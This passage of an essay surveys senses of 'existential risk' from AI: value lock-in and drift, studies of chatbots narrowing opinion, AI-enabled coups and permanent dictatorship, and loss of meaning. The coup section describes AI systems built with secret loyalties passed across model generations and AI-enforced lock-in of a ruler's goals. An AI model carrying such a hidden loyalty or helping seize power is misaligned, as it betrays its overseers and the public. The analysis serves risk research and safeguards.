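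AI could also make coordination easier. MacAskill describes treaties that AI systems enforce, in which each country checks that the other's military and police AIs will obey the agreement. If this worked, two countries could agree to protect things that neither would risk protecting alone.

The fourth premise doesn't require anyone to lock in values on purpose. A lost value could stay lost if competition never let up and the value remained a disadvantage, because any group that revived it would fall behind again. But a disadvantage can disappear. Protecting privacy, for example, might no longer hold a group back after some advance in encryption. Permanent loss is more plausible if nobody is left who wants the value back, or if the winners can prevent its return. Dafoe's 2020 essay includes the second possibility, in which competition spreads countries, companies or AIs that "lock-in bad values".

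All four premises could be true together, most plausibly if competition removed consciousness itself. Dafoe's present-day examples support the second premise, but they are not evidence about whether a loss would be permanent.

### Hanson: descendants' values have always drifted

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. He assumes that human culture is very flexible and has changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy. He also assumes that the pace of technological and economic change will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have very different values even if nobody builds powerful AI. They would be "unaligned", as researchers say of AI, and might become more powerful than us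 while we are still alive.

Hanson's objection challenges anyone who would call alien values in an AI an existential catastrophe but not be troubled by equally alien values in humans. He reports that most people who answered him online worried far more about AI because they presumed that humans would still share much more of what we value, but they couldn't explain much about why.

Biology may limit what humans can want. In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a paraphrase of one of Hanson's conversations, the researcher Katja Grace suggests that people's instrumental values change a lot while core values, such as experiencing happiness, hardly change. AI could have any values, because it isn't a biological creature. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be. But all those people had nearly the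 same bodies and brains, so the variety in their values is weak evidence of how far an AI's values could be from ours.

Others reply that AI would change values faster than anything before it. Hanson agrees about the speed, and imagines a decade with as much cultural change as a thousand years at present rates. Faster change makes drift more alarming, but the concern applies to human descendants as well.

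The scale of the change is a better reply. In the past, competition changed values while economies and governments still needed large numbers of people. To the objection that technology and competition have been good for humanity on the whole, Dafoe answers that conditions did not obviously improve after the invention of farming. They did improve after the industrial revolution, but perhaps because economies and governments depended on people, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. If AI ends that dependence, the trend of the last two hundred years is a poor guide to the future.

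The last difference is permanence. Societies accepted slavery for thousands of years but were still able to abolish it. If AI made some values impossible to change, that would be new. This is a reason to fear lock-in, but it does not answer Hanson's point about drift. Drift can also cause permanent losses without lock-in. For example, Latin is unlikely to return as a mother tongue, although nobody stopped languages from changing.

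In a January 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if Hanson is right about the facts, people who care about the future have a reason to steer it more, not less. Human values would otherwise drift until the future was worthless by our standards, even after we had fully understood it and thought it over. Hanson's side could answer that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us keep Greek values. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost everyone is glad to have their own values. Beings who wanted to create as much suffering as possible would also be glad that nobody had steered them toward other values.

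Carlsmith asks whether the ancient Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they had not controlled our values. Aristotle defended slavery, but if a good argument could have changed his mind, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. By this test, a change in values is a loss only if the earlier people would still reject it after understanding the reasons for it. Hanson doubts that reasons had much to do with past changes, which makes the test harder for future changes to pass.

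### How AI could fix values for good

MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. *AGI and Lock-in* defines global value lock-in as happening at a certain time if powerful actors could have ended up with many different values before then, but are very unlikely to adopt any outside a much smaller set afterward. This is slightly broader than "practically impossible to reverse", because it includes cases where the people in charge might be able to change course but never want to. MacAskill regards such cases as central.

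He summarizes their main mechanism, in which a dominant power wants to preserve a constitution that sets out its values:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so, for example by making all military and police robots obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
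4. It regularly reloads the original to check that later versions haven't drifted.

MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American Constitution. People can lock in their own values this way only if they know how to reliably give an AGI a goal. If they don't, an AI with unintended goals might still use the same method to preserve its goals.

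Values could also become fixed without a dominant power. Young people have often held different moral views from their parents, but designers will be able to choose the preferences of AI systems, and parents might one day choose those of their children. Each generation could then pass on its morality unchanged. People may also learn to edit their own minds. A believer might choose to be certain of a religion forever, and social pressure might push ordinary people to make themselves unable to accept views their community finds repugnant. If new technology also ended aging, the same people could keep their values and power indefinitely.

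History seems to count against lock-in, because almost nothing has lasted. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette wheel. The spin is unpredictable, but the ball always settles in one slot. New inventions, natural disasters and foreign rivals have upset past attempts to control the future. Once people have discovered nearly everything, new inventions will no longer do this, and advanced AI could help those in charge foresee most other shocks.

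The decisive moment might come before any of these technologies is complete. MacAskill uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for a situation in which leaders can secure their position for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Values could be locked in the same way if the world first agreed on a few minimal norms and these gradually led to more.

MacAskill guesses that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking control from humans. This is a personal judgment, and no one has tested the mechanisms behind it. The best historical cases are much weaker forms of lock-in. The values of the American founders have lasted about 250 years in a modified form. A crusade that began in 1209 helped to wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect, across Europe by 1350.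 This shows that force can end a way of life, but not that it can fix the values of all humanity. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, he named lock-in as a weak point of the argument and called his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Do language models already narrow opinion?

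Researchers have begun to test whether today's AI changes what people value or makes their opinions more alike. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some participants first discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The others read a fixed, AI-written text about the same dilemma.

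Those who had talked with a model then gave more weight to personal goals, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The shift was about a third to a half of a standard deviation. By the next task, which participants did without AI, it had shrunk almost to zero. The participants had moved in the same direction but had not detectably become more alike. The experiment can't show what years of daily use would do. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot designed to change people's moral judgments had effects that lasted two weeks.

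Writing with AI may have a stronger effect on what people say. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a language model. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may simply have let it do more of the writing.

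A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had three models revise them using the feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions had changed the meaning a little, in various directions, while the models changed it much more and all in a similar direction. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model told to correct only the grammar added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". The students couldn't reject such changes, so the test shows what models do to a text, not what its author would end up believing.

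Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied how a narrowing of opinion might become permanent. Companies train models on what people write, people absorb some of what the models write, and companies train the next models on what those people then write. A person who asks a model for a second opinion may therefore get their own opinion back and count it as new evidence.

Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Users gather evidence of their own but never talk to one another. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group becomes confident of a false answer whenever

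(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor by which old confidence is multiplied each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. If the factor is above 1, old confidence grows exponentially and outweighs new evidence, which arrives at a steady rate. If it is below 1, old confidence fades and the group finds the truth. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 are enough for the group to settle on a false answer, although people may trust a source less when it is backed by a larger crowd.

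The false belief lasts only while users' trust in the AI stays high. If that trust fell enough to keep the product below 1, new evidence would eventually correct the belief. The model also assumes that the question has a correct answer, which may not be true of a question such as how much privacy is worth.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents playing people who consulted an AI authority. The authority's opinions came from the agents themselves. On all four topics, which included population decline and the effects of a Supreme Court ruling, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. Real people usually have new evidence to consider, but the agents had none.

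Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, diversity should start to fall faster when a new version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one. This happened at all three version changes they could test, on their main measure. Over the long term, diversity on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active users, they found a decline on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

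Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The data show what people typed into a chatbot, which can change even if their beliefs don't. Even a proven loss of diversity would be far from value lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it. Researchers would also have to show that the loss continues after people change models or stop using them, that it affects the values of people with power, and that later generations couldn't undo it, and no study has shown any of these.

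### A world that freezes today's morality

Suppose the leading countries agree to train every AI system to uphold the moral views most people hold today, and make the agreement impossible to change. Nobody dies and most people are pleased. This is lock-in without erosion or drift. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose the frozen world is worth 400 in the invented units used earlier, while an open future has a 25% chance of great moral progress, which would make it worth 3,400, and a 75% chance of being worth 200. The open future's expected value is 1,000, so freezing morality loses 60% of that value. This loss is an existential catastrophe in Greaves's test at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold. A pessimist who puts the chance of great progress at 5% expects the open future to be worth 360, and should see the freeze as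 a slight improvement.

MacAskill has reasons to side with the optimist here, even though he doubts that progress is likely. According to a summary of his *Better Futures* series, he thinks the best possible future is a very narrow target, which humanity would have to aim at deliberately and may well miss. Today's morality would have to be remarkably good to have hit that target already, and if people in most earlier centuries had locked in their moral views, they would have preserved some that we now find appalling.

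People could also lock in only a few rules, such as a ban on slavery, and leave other moral questions open, or they could lock in only a procedure for changing the rules. Carlsmith similarly says that steering the future doesn't have to mean locking in our specific values now. But a procedure can be biased too, and if nobody can change it, its designers' mistakes become permanent.

### A world that freely chooses alien values

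Now suppose that people face no pressure from rivals. After centuries of open debate, they decide to merge into shared minds, and they stop caring about privacy, individuality or romantic love. By the standards of most people today, they have lost much of what makes life good, but they disagree and can explain why.

This is drift, because nobody was under competitive pressure and nobody fixed the outcome. Hanson would probably let them go ahead. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that we must free our artificial descendants to "choose what they will become". Greaves's test can't settle the case until someone decides whose values to use. The merger may be an existential catastrophe by our present values but no loss at all by the values we would have after hearing the whole debate.

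Free choice isn't enough to make an outcome good, since a society could freely choose to maximize suffering. It also matters whether people can still reconsider. If the shared minds could separate again, or some people kept the old way of life and the resources to continue it, much of what we value could still return. But if everyone removed their own capacity to want anything else, they would have freely chosen a lock-in, and a mistake in the debate would be permanent.

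## Threats to democracy and the risk of permanent dictatorship

A ruler can also take away people's chance to reconsider. The claim that AI is an existential threat to democracy can mean that AI might end democracy in a particular country. This uses "existential" in the relative sense, for a threat to something smaller than humanity. The claim can also mean that AI might make a worldwide dictatorship permanent, which fits Bostrom's 2002 definition. Spain and Chile both lost their democracies and later regained them, so evidence that AI endangers elections does not by itself show that AI could make a dictatorship permanent.

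### Harris: existential for whom?

Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, argued for the relative use. She was speaking at the US embassy in London on November 1, the day before she joined the British government's summit on AI safety. She started with the usual meaning, saying that people call AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons existential threats because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity". But she also said the bioweapons "could endanger the lives of millions", which fits a global catastrophe better, since humanity would survive the loss of millions.

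Harris then turned to harms that AI was already causing and that, "to many people, also feel existential". She asked whether each of these was not existential too:

- A faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his healthcare plan (existential "for him").
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs ("for her").
- Biased facial recognition sends a young father to prison for something he didn't do ("for his family").
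- People around the world can't tell fact from fiction because of AI-made disinformation ("for democracy").

In Harris's examples, the man might die without treatment, so his existence could literally be at stake. For the woman, "existential" seems to mean something closer to "devastating", unless the abuse becomes lethal. A prison term can break up the father's family, but a court can release him, whereas Bostrom's example of a terminal harm to one person was a life sentence. Only the disinformation example is worldwide. It would fit the original definition if people everywhere permanently lost the ability to govern themselves, but Harris didn't claim that they would.

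She concluded that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals, communities and institutions. Her argument changes what is at risk but keeps the urgency of the word "existential". By Sartori's standard this is fairly honest, because "for him" and "for democracy" make clear whose existence is meant. The urgency is harder to justify. There is a special reason to prevent human extinction, because extinction would affect everyone and nobody could ever recover from it. There is also good reason to help the man who lost his healthcare, because he is suffering an injustice now and an official could put it right, but calling his situation existential doesn't strengthen that reason.

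Her choice still has some merit. The harms are already happening, while extinction from AI is a forecast, and the difference between his own death and humanity's matters little to a man who is about to die. A government that worried only about the largest threats might neglect people it could easily help. Harris also called the largest threats profound and said they demanded global action, and Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* later cited the speech as a sign that she took existential risk seriously.

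White House officials made clear that Harris included this part of the speech intentionally, according to a news report reproduced by Tech Oversight (2024). In the same report, Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's lead official on the summit, called the distinction between short-term and long-term risks "overblown" because companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than existing ones. But Clifford was talking about when the risks would arrive, which doesn't determine whether they are existential. A danger that arrives next year might affect one patient or the whole species.

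The main objection to the relative use of "existential" is that the word no longer ranks harms. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, and each crash is existential for the person it kills. An official who hears that two threats are existential in this sense doesn't learn which is larger. The Spectator's *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023) complains that sometimes the issue really is that AI might kill everyone. It also objects that people already spread disinformation and imprison the innocent without AI. This is true, but it is a weaker objection because AI could make the same wrongs easier to commit and more common.

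The relative use of "existential" can mislead readers without a phrase specifying whose existence is at risk, and that phrase is easily dropped. The White House's *ICYMI*, a round-up of press coverage, lists the New York Times headline "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris", which doesn't specify whose existence is in question.

### Caplan: why totalitarian regimes have ended

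*The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book, examines the risk of permanent dictatorship without focusing on AI. Caplan writes that governments in countries such as Russia, Germany and China killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He says they needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to try to turn ordinary people into their willing servants.

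The totalitarian regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao didn't last long. Hitler's Reich survived for less than thirteen years. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to relatively normal lives after Mao. Caplan's central question, in excerpts he posted on Econlib (2005), is whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or these regimes ended by accident. If such regimes are bound to fail quickly, they probably don't count as a global catastrophic risk, but if the earlier ones failed through bad luck, future dictators could learn from their mistakes.

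Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime's survival depends mainly on succession, because power has to pass to people who still believe in the system. A totalitarian state with freer neighbors therefore faces a dilemma. If it lets its future leaders learn from the outside world, they may lose their faith in the system, but if it doesn't, the country falls dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals. A technology that solved the problem of succession, for instance by keeping one dictator alive for centuries, might also let a regime escape it.

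In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. Spread evenly, that is about half a percent per century. Caplan admits that the number involves guesswork. It is also not quite an estimate of existential risk, because it includes regimes that would eventually fall as well as any that never would. If humanity would otherwise flourish for a million years, losing a whole millennium would take away only 0.1% of that time.

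Caplan also warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. Bostrom had suggested that a democratic world government might be one of the few ways to stop the erosion of values. The disagreement is partly about how large the other dangers are. Nuclear war was the only threat in the 2008 book that worried Caplan, so he saw little to gain from uniting the world against the rest. Someone who thinks AI is fairly likely to kill everyone would have more reason to accept the risk of a world government.

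### Soldiers and officials who could refuse

Rulers' dependence on soldiers and officials also limits coups, because these people can refuse to take part. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the American attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI would remove this check, because a leader could replace the people who might refuse. They describe three ways for a small group, or even one person, to gain the necessary power:

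- **Open loyalty to a leader.** During a crisis, a military hurriedly buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has specified what they should do when the two conflict, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has its AI systems build the next generation to serve the boss while appearing to serve everyone. Each generation passes the loyalty on, and eventually the armed forces buy a system that has it.
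- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials are the only people who can use AI that surpasses human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking. They might use it to design an autonomous army, or to take over the one the state already has.

The plotters wouldn't need to control every weapon. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Strikes and civil disobedience might not work afterward, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped with the coup.

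As in gradual disempowerment, the state stops needing its people, but here somebody brings this about in order to rule. Replacing people with AI would also ease Caplan's dilemma. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a regime can hardly ensure that its human supporters never waver, but could much more easily get permanent loyalty from AI supporters. An AI official could presumably also study a rival country's science without being tempted by its freedoms.

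No one has yet staged such a coup, so the argument that one could happen rests on reasoning about future AI and on comparisons with ordinary coups. Davidson and colleagues said in April 2025 that it would take far more capable systems than existed then, and that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would have been very difficult at the time. They also expect strong pressure for military AI to obey the law. Their proposed safeguards include buying military AI from several suppliers, auditing models for secret loyalties, and making sure that no single person directs enough military AI to seize power. They believe such measures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts early.

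### From one country to permanent world rule

A coup in one country, even one carried out without human soldiers, would be an existential catastrophe only if the country then gained control of the rest of the world and its rulers made that control permanent.

Davidson and colleagues spend much less time on these steps than on the coup itself. They suggest that a country with a large lead in AI might stop others from developing it, invent weapons that change the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did, or outgrow everyone else economically. To explain how a dictatorship could become permanent, they rely on *AGI and Lock-in*, which describes AI systems that could preserve a ruler's goals indefinitely. They concede that other states could prevent a lock-in if the plotters controlled only one state, although governments might agree not to interfere with one another and then lock in that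 agreement.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run because the technology crosses borders, secret police can't frighten a disobedient AI system into compliance, and automation will leave regimes with more unemployed and discontented citizens. Public discontent is a weak objection to the coup scenario, since the ruler could use robots against the citizens. AI disobedience is a better objection, but a regime that loses control of its AI may lose power to the AI rather than to its people. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *AI-enabled coups*, thinks an attempted coup would make this outcome more likely, since the plotters would have to trust AI in order to seize power and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check.

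80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes such outcomes as not particularly likely, because a regime that tried to lock itself in would face serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. The organization's *Extreme power concentration* still ranks the concentration of power through AI among the world's most pressing issues. These judgments are compatible because even a small chance of a permanent loss can matter a great deal, and a few people could do terrible harm with AI without ruling forever.

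### Bengio: democracy as a safeguard

Democracy may also help to prevent other catastrophes. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) discusses the survival of democracy and of humanity together. It is part of the Journal of Democracy symposium "Artificial Intelligence and Democracy", introduced by *Will AI End Democracy?* Bengio values democracy for its own sake, but also argues that authoritarian governments are more likely to make unsafe decisions about powerful AI. A dictator with nobody to object may act very confidently on a mistaken belief, and will probably care more about keeping power than about risks to humanity. Bengio compares this to a machine-learning system that considers only one interpretation of its data, and democratic decision-making to one that weighs every plausible interpretation.

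If Bengio is right, the loss of democracy is an existential risk factor in Ord's sense, even where the loss is local and temporary. The comparison with machine learning illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it. Evidence about how different governments have handled dangerous technologies would be more persuasive. A democracy built and used the first nuclear weapons, so checks and balances don't guarantee caution.

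Bengio worries that if one democratic country controlled the most advanced AI and its democracy then collapsed, all of humanity could be in danger. He proposes a network of research labs in several democracies, so that the others would have comparable AI if one country's democracy failed. Safety rules can work against this aim. Licensing only a few labs to develop the most dangerous systems might prevent accidents, but it would give the people who run those labs a great deal of power.

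Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* uses "catastrophic" for the wider group of harms, which includes harm to human rights and democracy as well as outcomes in which a large fraction of humanity dies. Damage to democracy can be catastrophic in this sense without being permanent.

### A scale of political cases

The table lists political cases in order of increasing reach and shows whether each meets the conditions of scope, severity and permanence. "Severe" means severe for the people living under the regime.

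| Case | Worldwide? | Severe? | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes disrupt an election, and a court orders a new vote | No | No | No |
| A government uses AI to end free elections in one country | No | Yes | Usually not |
| A regime kills a large part of its own population and soon falls | No | Yes | No |
| AI makes a dictatorship in one country impossible to remove | No | Yes | Yes |
| Every country becomes an autocracy, but they remain rivals | Yes | Disputed | Uncertain |
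| A world dictatorship falls after a thousand years | Yes | Yes | No |
| A mild world government makes itself impossible to change | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| A brutal world dictatorship makes itself impossible to remove | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last case clearly meets every condition. The definition can exclude even a regime like the Khmer Rouge, which killed roughly a quarter of Cambodia's people in less than four years.

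Evidence already exists for the second case, the use of AI against democracy in one country. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features that help authoritarianism don't depend on the type of regime. These features include too much reliance on automation, centralized personal data and gaps in oversight. The systems don't have to be accurate or advanced to help a government repress people, but it doesn't follow that they could keep that government in power forever.

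Reasonable people could disagree about whether a permanent dictatorship in one country would be an existential catastrophe, because the country's present size may be a poor guide to its share of the future. Suppose the world's future is worth 1,000 of the invented units used earlier, and the regime destroys 95% of the value of whatever it controls. If the country accounts for 20% of the future, the loss is 190 units, or 19%. But the country could outgrow its rivals without invading anyone. If it came to account for 80% of the future, the loss would be 76%, which passes Greaves's 50% threshold but not the 90% one.

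A world of rival autocracies is harder to classify. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections. Few people would say those countries have suffered an existential catastrophe, partly because some of them may yet become democracies. If the last democracies disappeared, dissidents would lose an example to point to and a place to flee. But rival governments could still weaken or overthrow one another, and people could still rebel. If AI made each of these governments impossible to remove, however, humanity could be locked into tyranny even without a world government.

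A dictatorship that ends after a thousand years turns out not to be permanent. Under Greaves's expected-value test, the takeover could still count as an existential catastrophe if it had looked permanent at the time.

The mild world government raises the same question as freezing today's morality. Its citizens might be safe, prosperous and content, and a majority might have voted to create it. Whether it is a catastrophe depends on how much better the future would be if people could still change it.

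## Loss of meaning: the existentialist reading

Some writers fear that the contented citizens of a mild world government may stop living lives of their own because everything is arranged for them, even if they could vote the government out next year. Hammerton (2024), in a review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, calls superintelligence an "existential" threat if it could destroy humanity, and an "existentialist" threat if people could survive and prosper but have nothing left to live for.

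The word "existentialist" has another use that is easy to confuse with this one. In Blackman's podcast episode *Existentialist Risk*, the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that an AI with general intelligence would be free to reject the values its makers gave it. Their argument is about the machine's existentialist choice, not people's sense of purpose.

### What existentialists mean by existence

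Existentialists usually keep the word "existence" for the way a person exists, not the way a stone does. People find themselves with a body, a past and other people around them, and have to work out what this means and what to do about it. No God, law of nature or theory of history guarantees the answer. People also know that they will die, so choosing one life means giving up others.

In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) point out that some of the philosophers behind this tradition were already thinking about extinction. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard opened *Fear and Trembling* (1843) by picturing generations that follow one another like leaves in a forest, all bound for oblivion. Thirty years later, Friedrich Nietzsche imagined a star cooling and the "clever beasts" who had invented knowledge dying with it.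 Both asked how one person should live rather than how humanity might avoid this end. Kierkegaard's answer was faith, and Nietzsche's was creating one's own values.

AI could threaten existence in this sense even if everyone stayed alive and comfortable. It might interpret and choose for people, or leave them free to choose but with nothing that needed doing.

### Eisikovits and Vallor: judgment and self-understanding

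Eisikovits (2023), in *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, argues that AI degrades abilities and experiences people consider essential to being human. People routinely judge whom to hire, who should get a loan or what to watch, and they are likely to get worse at making these judgments as they leave more of them to algorithms. Recommendation systems replace happy accidents, such as stumbling on a place one comes to love, with prediction. If ChatGPT ends writing assignments, teachers lose an important way to teach critical thinking. Eisikovits expects the species to survive these losses, but in an "impoverished" form.

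The essay also calls fears of catastrophe overblown, because AI was far from being able to make and carry out complicated plans. That assessment has dated quickly. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, cites an estimate that the length of the tasks AI can perform doubles every seven months. The essay's argument about judgment doesn't depend on AI being weak, and people can hand more over to more capable AI. But the argument isn't evidence against the risk of extinction, since AI could erode people's judgment and later kill them.

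The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who wrote *The AI Mirror* (2024), told the magazine Nautilus that AI is a fairly imminent threat to "the existential significance of human life". She blames both the automation of thinking and the story people tell about AI. *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves*, a review of her book in Comment, quotes her term for the effect of automation, "moral deskilling". People become fair or courageous through practice, which they lose if machines do the moral reasoning.

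In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor worries that the story of superhuman AI changes how people see themselves. She recalls asking Bengio at a conference in 2023 how a system without empathy or conscious self-reflection could be "superhuman". He replied by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. AI researchers once wanted to match the human mind, she says, while OpenAI's charter now defines artificial general intelligence by performance at "economically valuable work". People who accept this definition of intelligence may come to see themselves as slow and faulty producers of output. When somebody points out at a lecture that a chatbot only generates expected patterns of language, someone in the audience is likely to reply that people do the same.

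Replies from lecture audiences don't show how common this belief is, or that AI caused it. A person can also believe that the brain is a machine and still hold people responsible for what they do. Vallor herself calls humans biological machines, though rare ones that "make ourselves". The reviewer in Comment objects that if we are machines, it is hard to see the harm in leaving unpleasant tasks to other machines. Vallor can answer that making ourselves is the one task we can't hand over, because a self that somebody else made would not be our own work.

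### *Calamity Theory*: whose existence?

Schuster and Woods complain that they have not seen any essay or interview in which someone in the field of existential risk discusses what "existential" means. Greaves has since considered whether the word fits, though not its connection with existentialism. The omission matters less than they suggest, because "existential" can simply refer to existence, as it does when logicians call "there is" an existential quantifier.

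A more serious complaint is that the field treats humanity as a single thing in danger, while existentialism at its best starts from people with bodies, in unequal situations. Schuster and Woods prefer the existentialism of Simone de Beauvoir, who analyzed the experience of being a woman, and Frantz Fanon, who analyzed the experience of race. They think reducing existential risk makes sense only as a response to concrete suffering, such as that caused by racism or economic oppression. That is too strong, because a large enough asteroid would kill rich and poor alike. But inequality matters a great deal to arguments about meaning. When a company automates hiring, its managers lose practice in judging applicants, while the applicants never had that power. Vallor expects human teachers and carers to become a luxury, with AI substitutes for everyone else.

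Schuster and Woods also accuse Bostrom of wanting to "de-existentialize" people. He treats death and human weakness as problems for technology to solve, whereas existentialists think a life has meaning partly because it is fragile and will end. They conclude that for Bostrom "the greatest existential risk is to remain existential". This is an exaggeration, since his definition allows a mature civilization to leave its most radical technologies unused. But the two senses of "existential" can conflict, because a being that could neither die nor fail might be safe from every existential risk and yet no longer exist in the existentialist sense.

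The philosopher Ray Brassier, whom Schuster and Woods discuss at length, asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as facts that nobody can change. It seems odd to tell a cancer patient that the disease is part of what gives life meaning. Schuster and Woods also mention an informal poll by Anders Sandberg, in which many transhumanists said they had come to the movement in search of meaning.

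### *Deep Utopia*: purpose when nobody needs you

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people develop superintelligence safely, use it well, and then reach a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort serves no practical purpose. Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk", therefore treats the loss of purpose as a problem that arises when AI development succeeds.

Hammerton explains that Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of the problem. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work, and Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport and conversation could cope with that. In "deep redundancy", many leisure activities lose their point too. Nobody needs to exercise if tiny robots can condition the body during sleep, or to study if AI can put knowledge directly into the brain. In a 2024 Clearer Thinking interview, *The path to utopia (with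 Nick Bostrom)*, he adds that AI might become better company than people, so even friends would no longer need each other. He compares everyday necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together, and wonders whether people without those necessities would become "contented pleasure blobs".

Bostrom is still optimistic. He thinks people are too quick to look down on pleasure, and that they could combine it with beauty and understanding. They could also give themselves "artificial purpose", as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole by using a club, so a machine that drops it in doesn't help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* questions whether artificially preserved meaning could satisfy people. Most golfers today also have families or jobs that need them, so their enjoyment of golf is weak evidence that a life of nothing but games would be enough.

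Whether such lives could be meaningful depends on the theory of meaning. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must be directed toward the good in a way that produces value, which redundant people could not do. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have more opportunity to do so than we have. He also thinks other goods might make up for any loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh lost meaning against gains in pleasure or beauty, so nobody can say whether the exchange is worth making.

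### From "existential" to "existential risk"

The existentialist sense of the word causes trouble when someone draws conclusions that only the technical sense supports:

1. AI threatens what gives human life its meaning.
2. AI is therefore an existential threat.
3. Preventing existential threats deserves priority over nearly everything else.
4. Preventing the loss of meaning therefore deserves that priority.

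"Existential" refers to meaning in life in the second line, and to extinction or permanent loss of potential in the third. The usual argument for prioritizing existential risks is that humanity could never recover from them, but the first line contains nothing about recovery.

Eisikovits avoids this mistake by stating that the danger is existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense", and claims no special priority for it. Descriptions of Vallor's work are less careful. According to the summary of a review, *Shannon Vallor's Wise Polemic against AI Enthusiasm* (2025), she argues that humanity faces "no greater existential threat" than failing to preserve the difference between human experience and AI's imitations of it. This claim is much stronger if the threats being compared include extinction than if they are only threats to meaning. Vox's headline *Shannon Vallor says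 AI does present an existential risk* (2024) also uses the technical term for her view, although it adds that this is not the risk readers have in mind.

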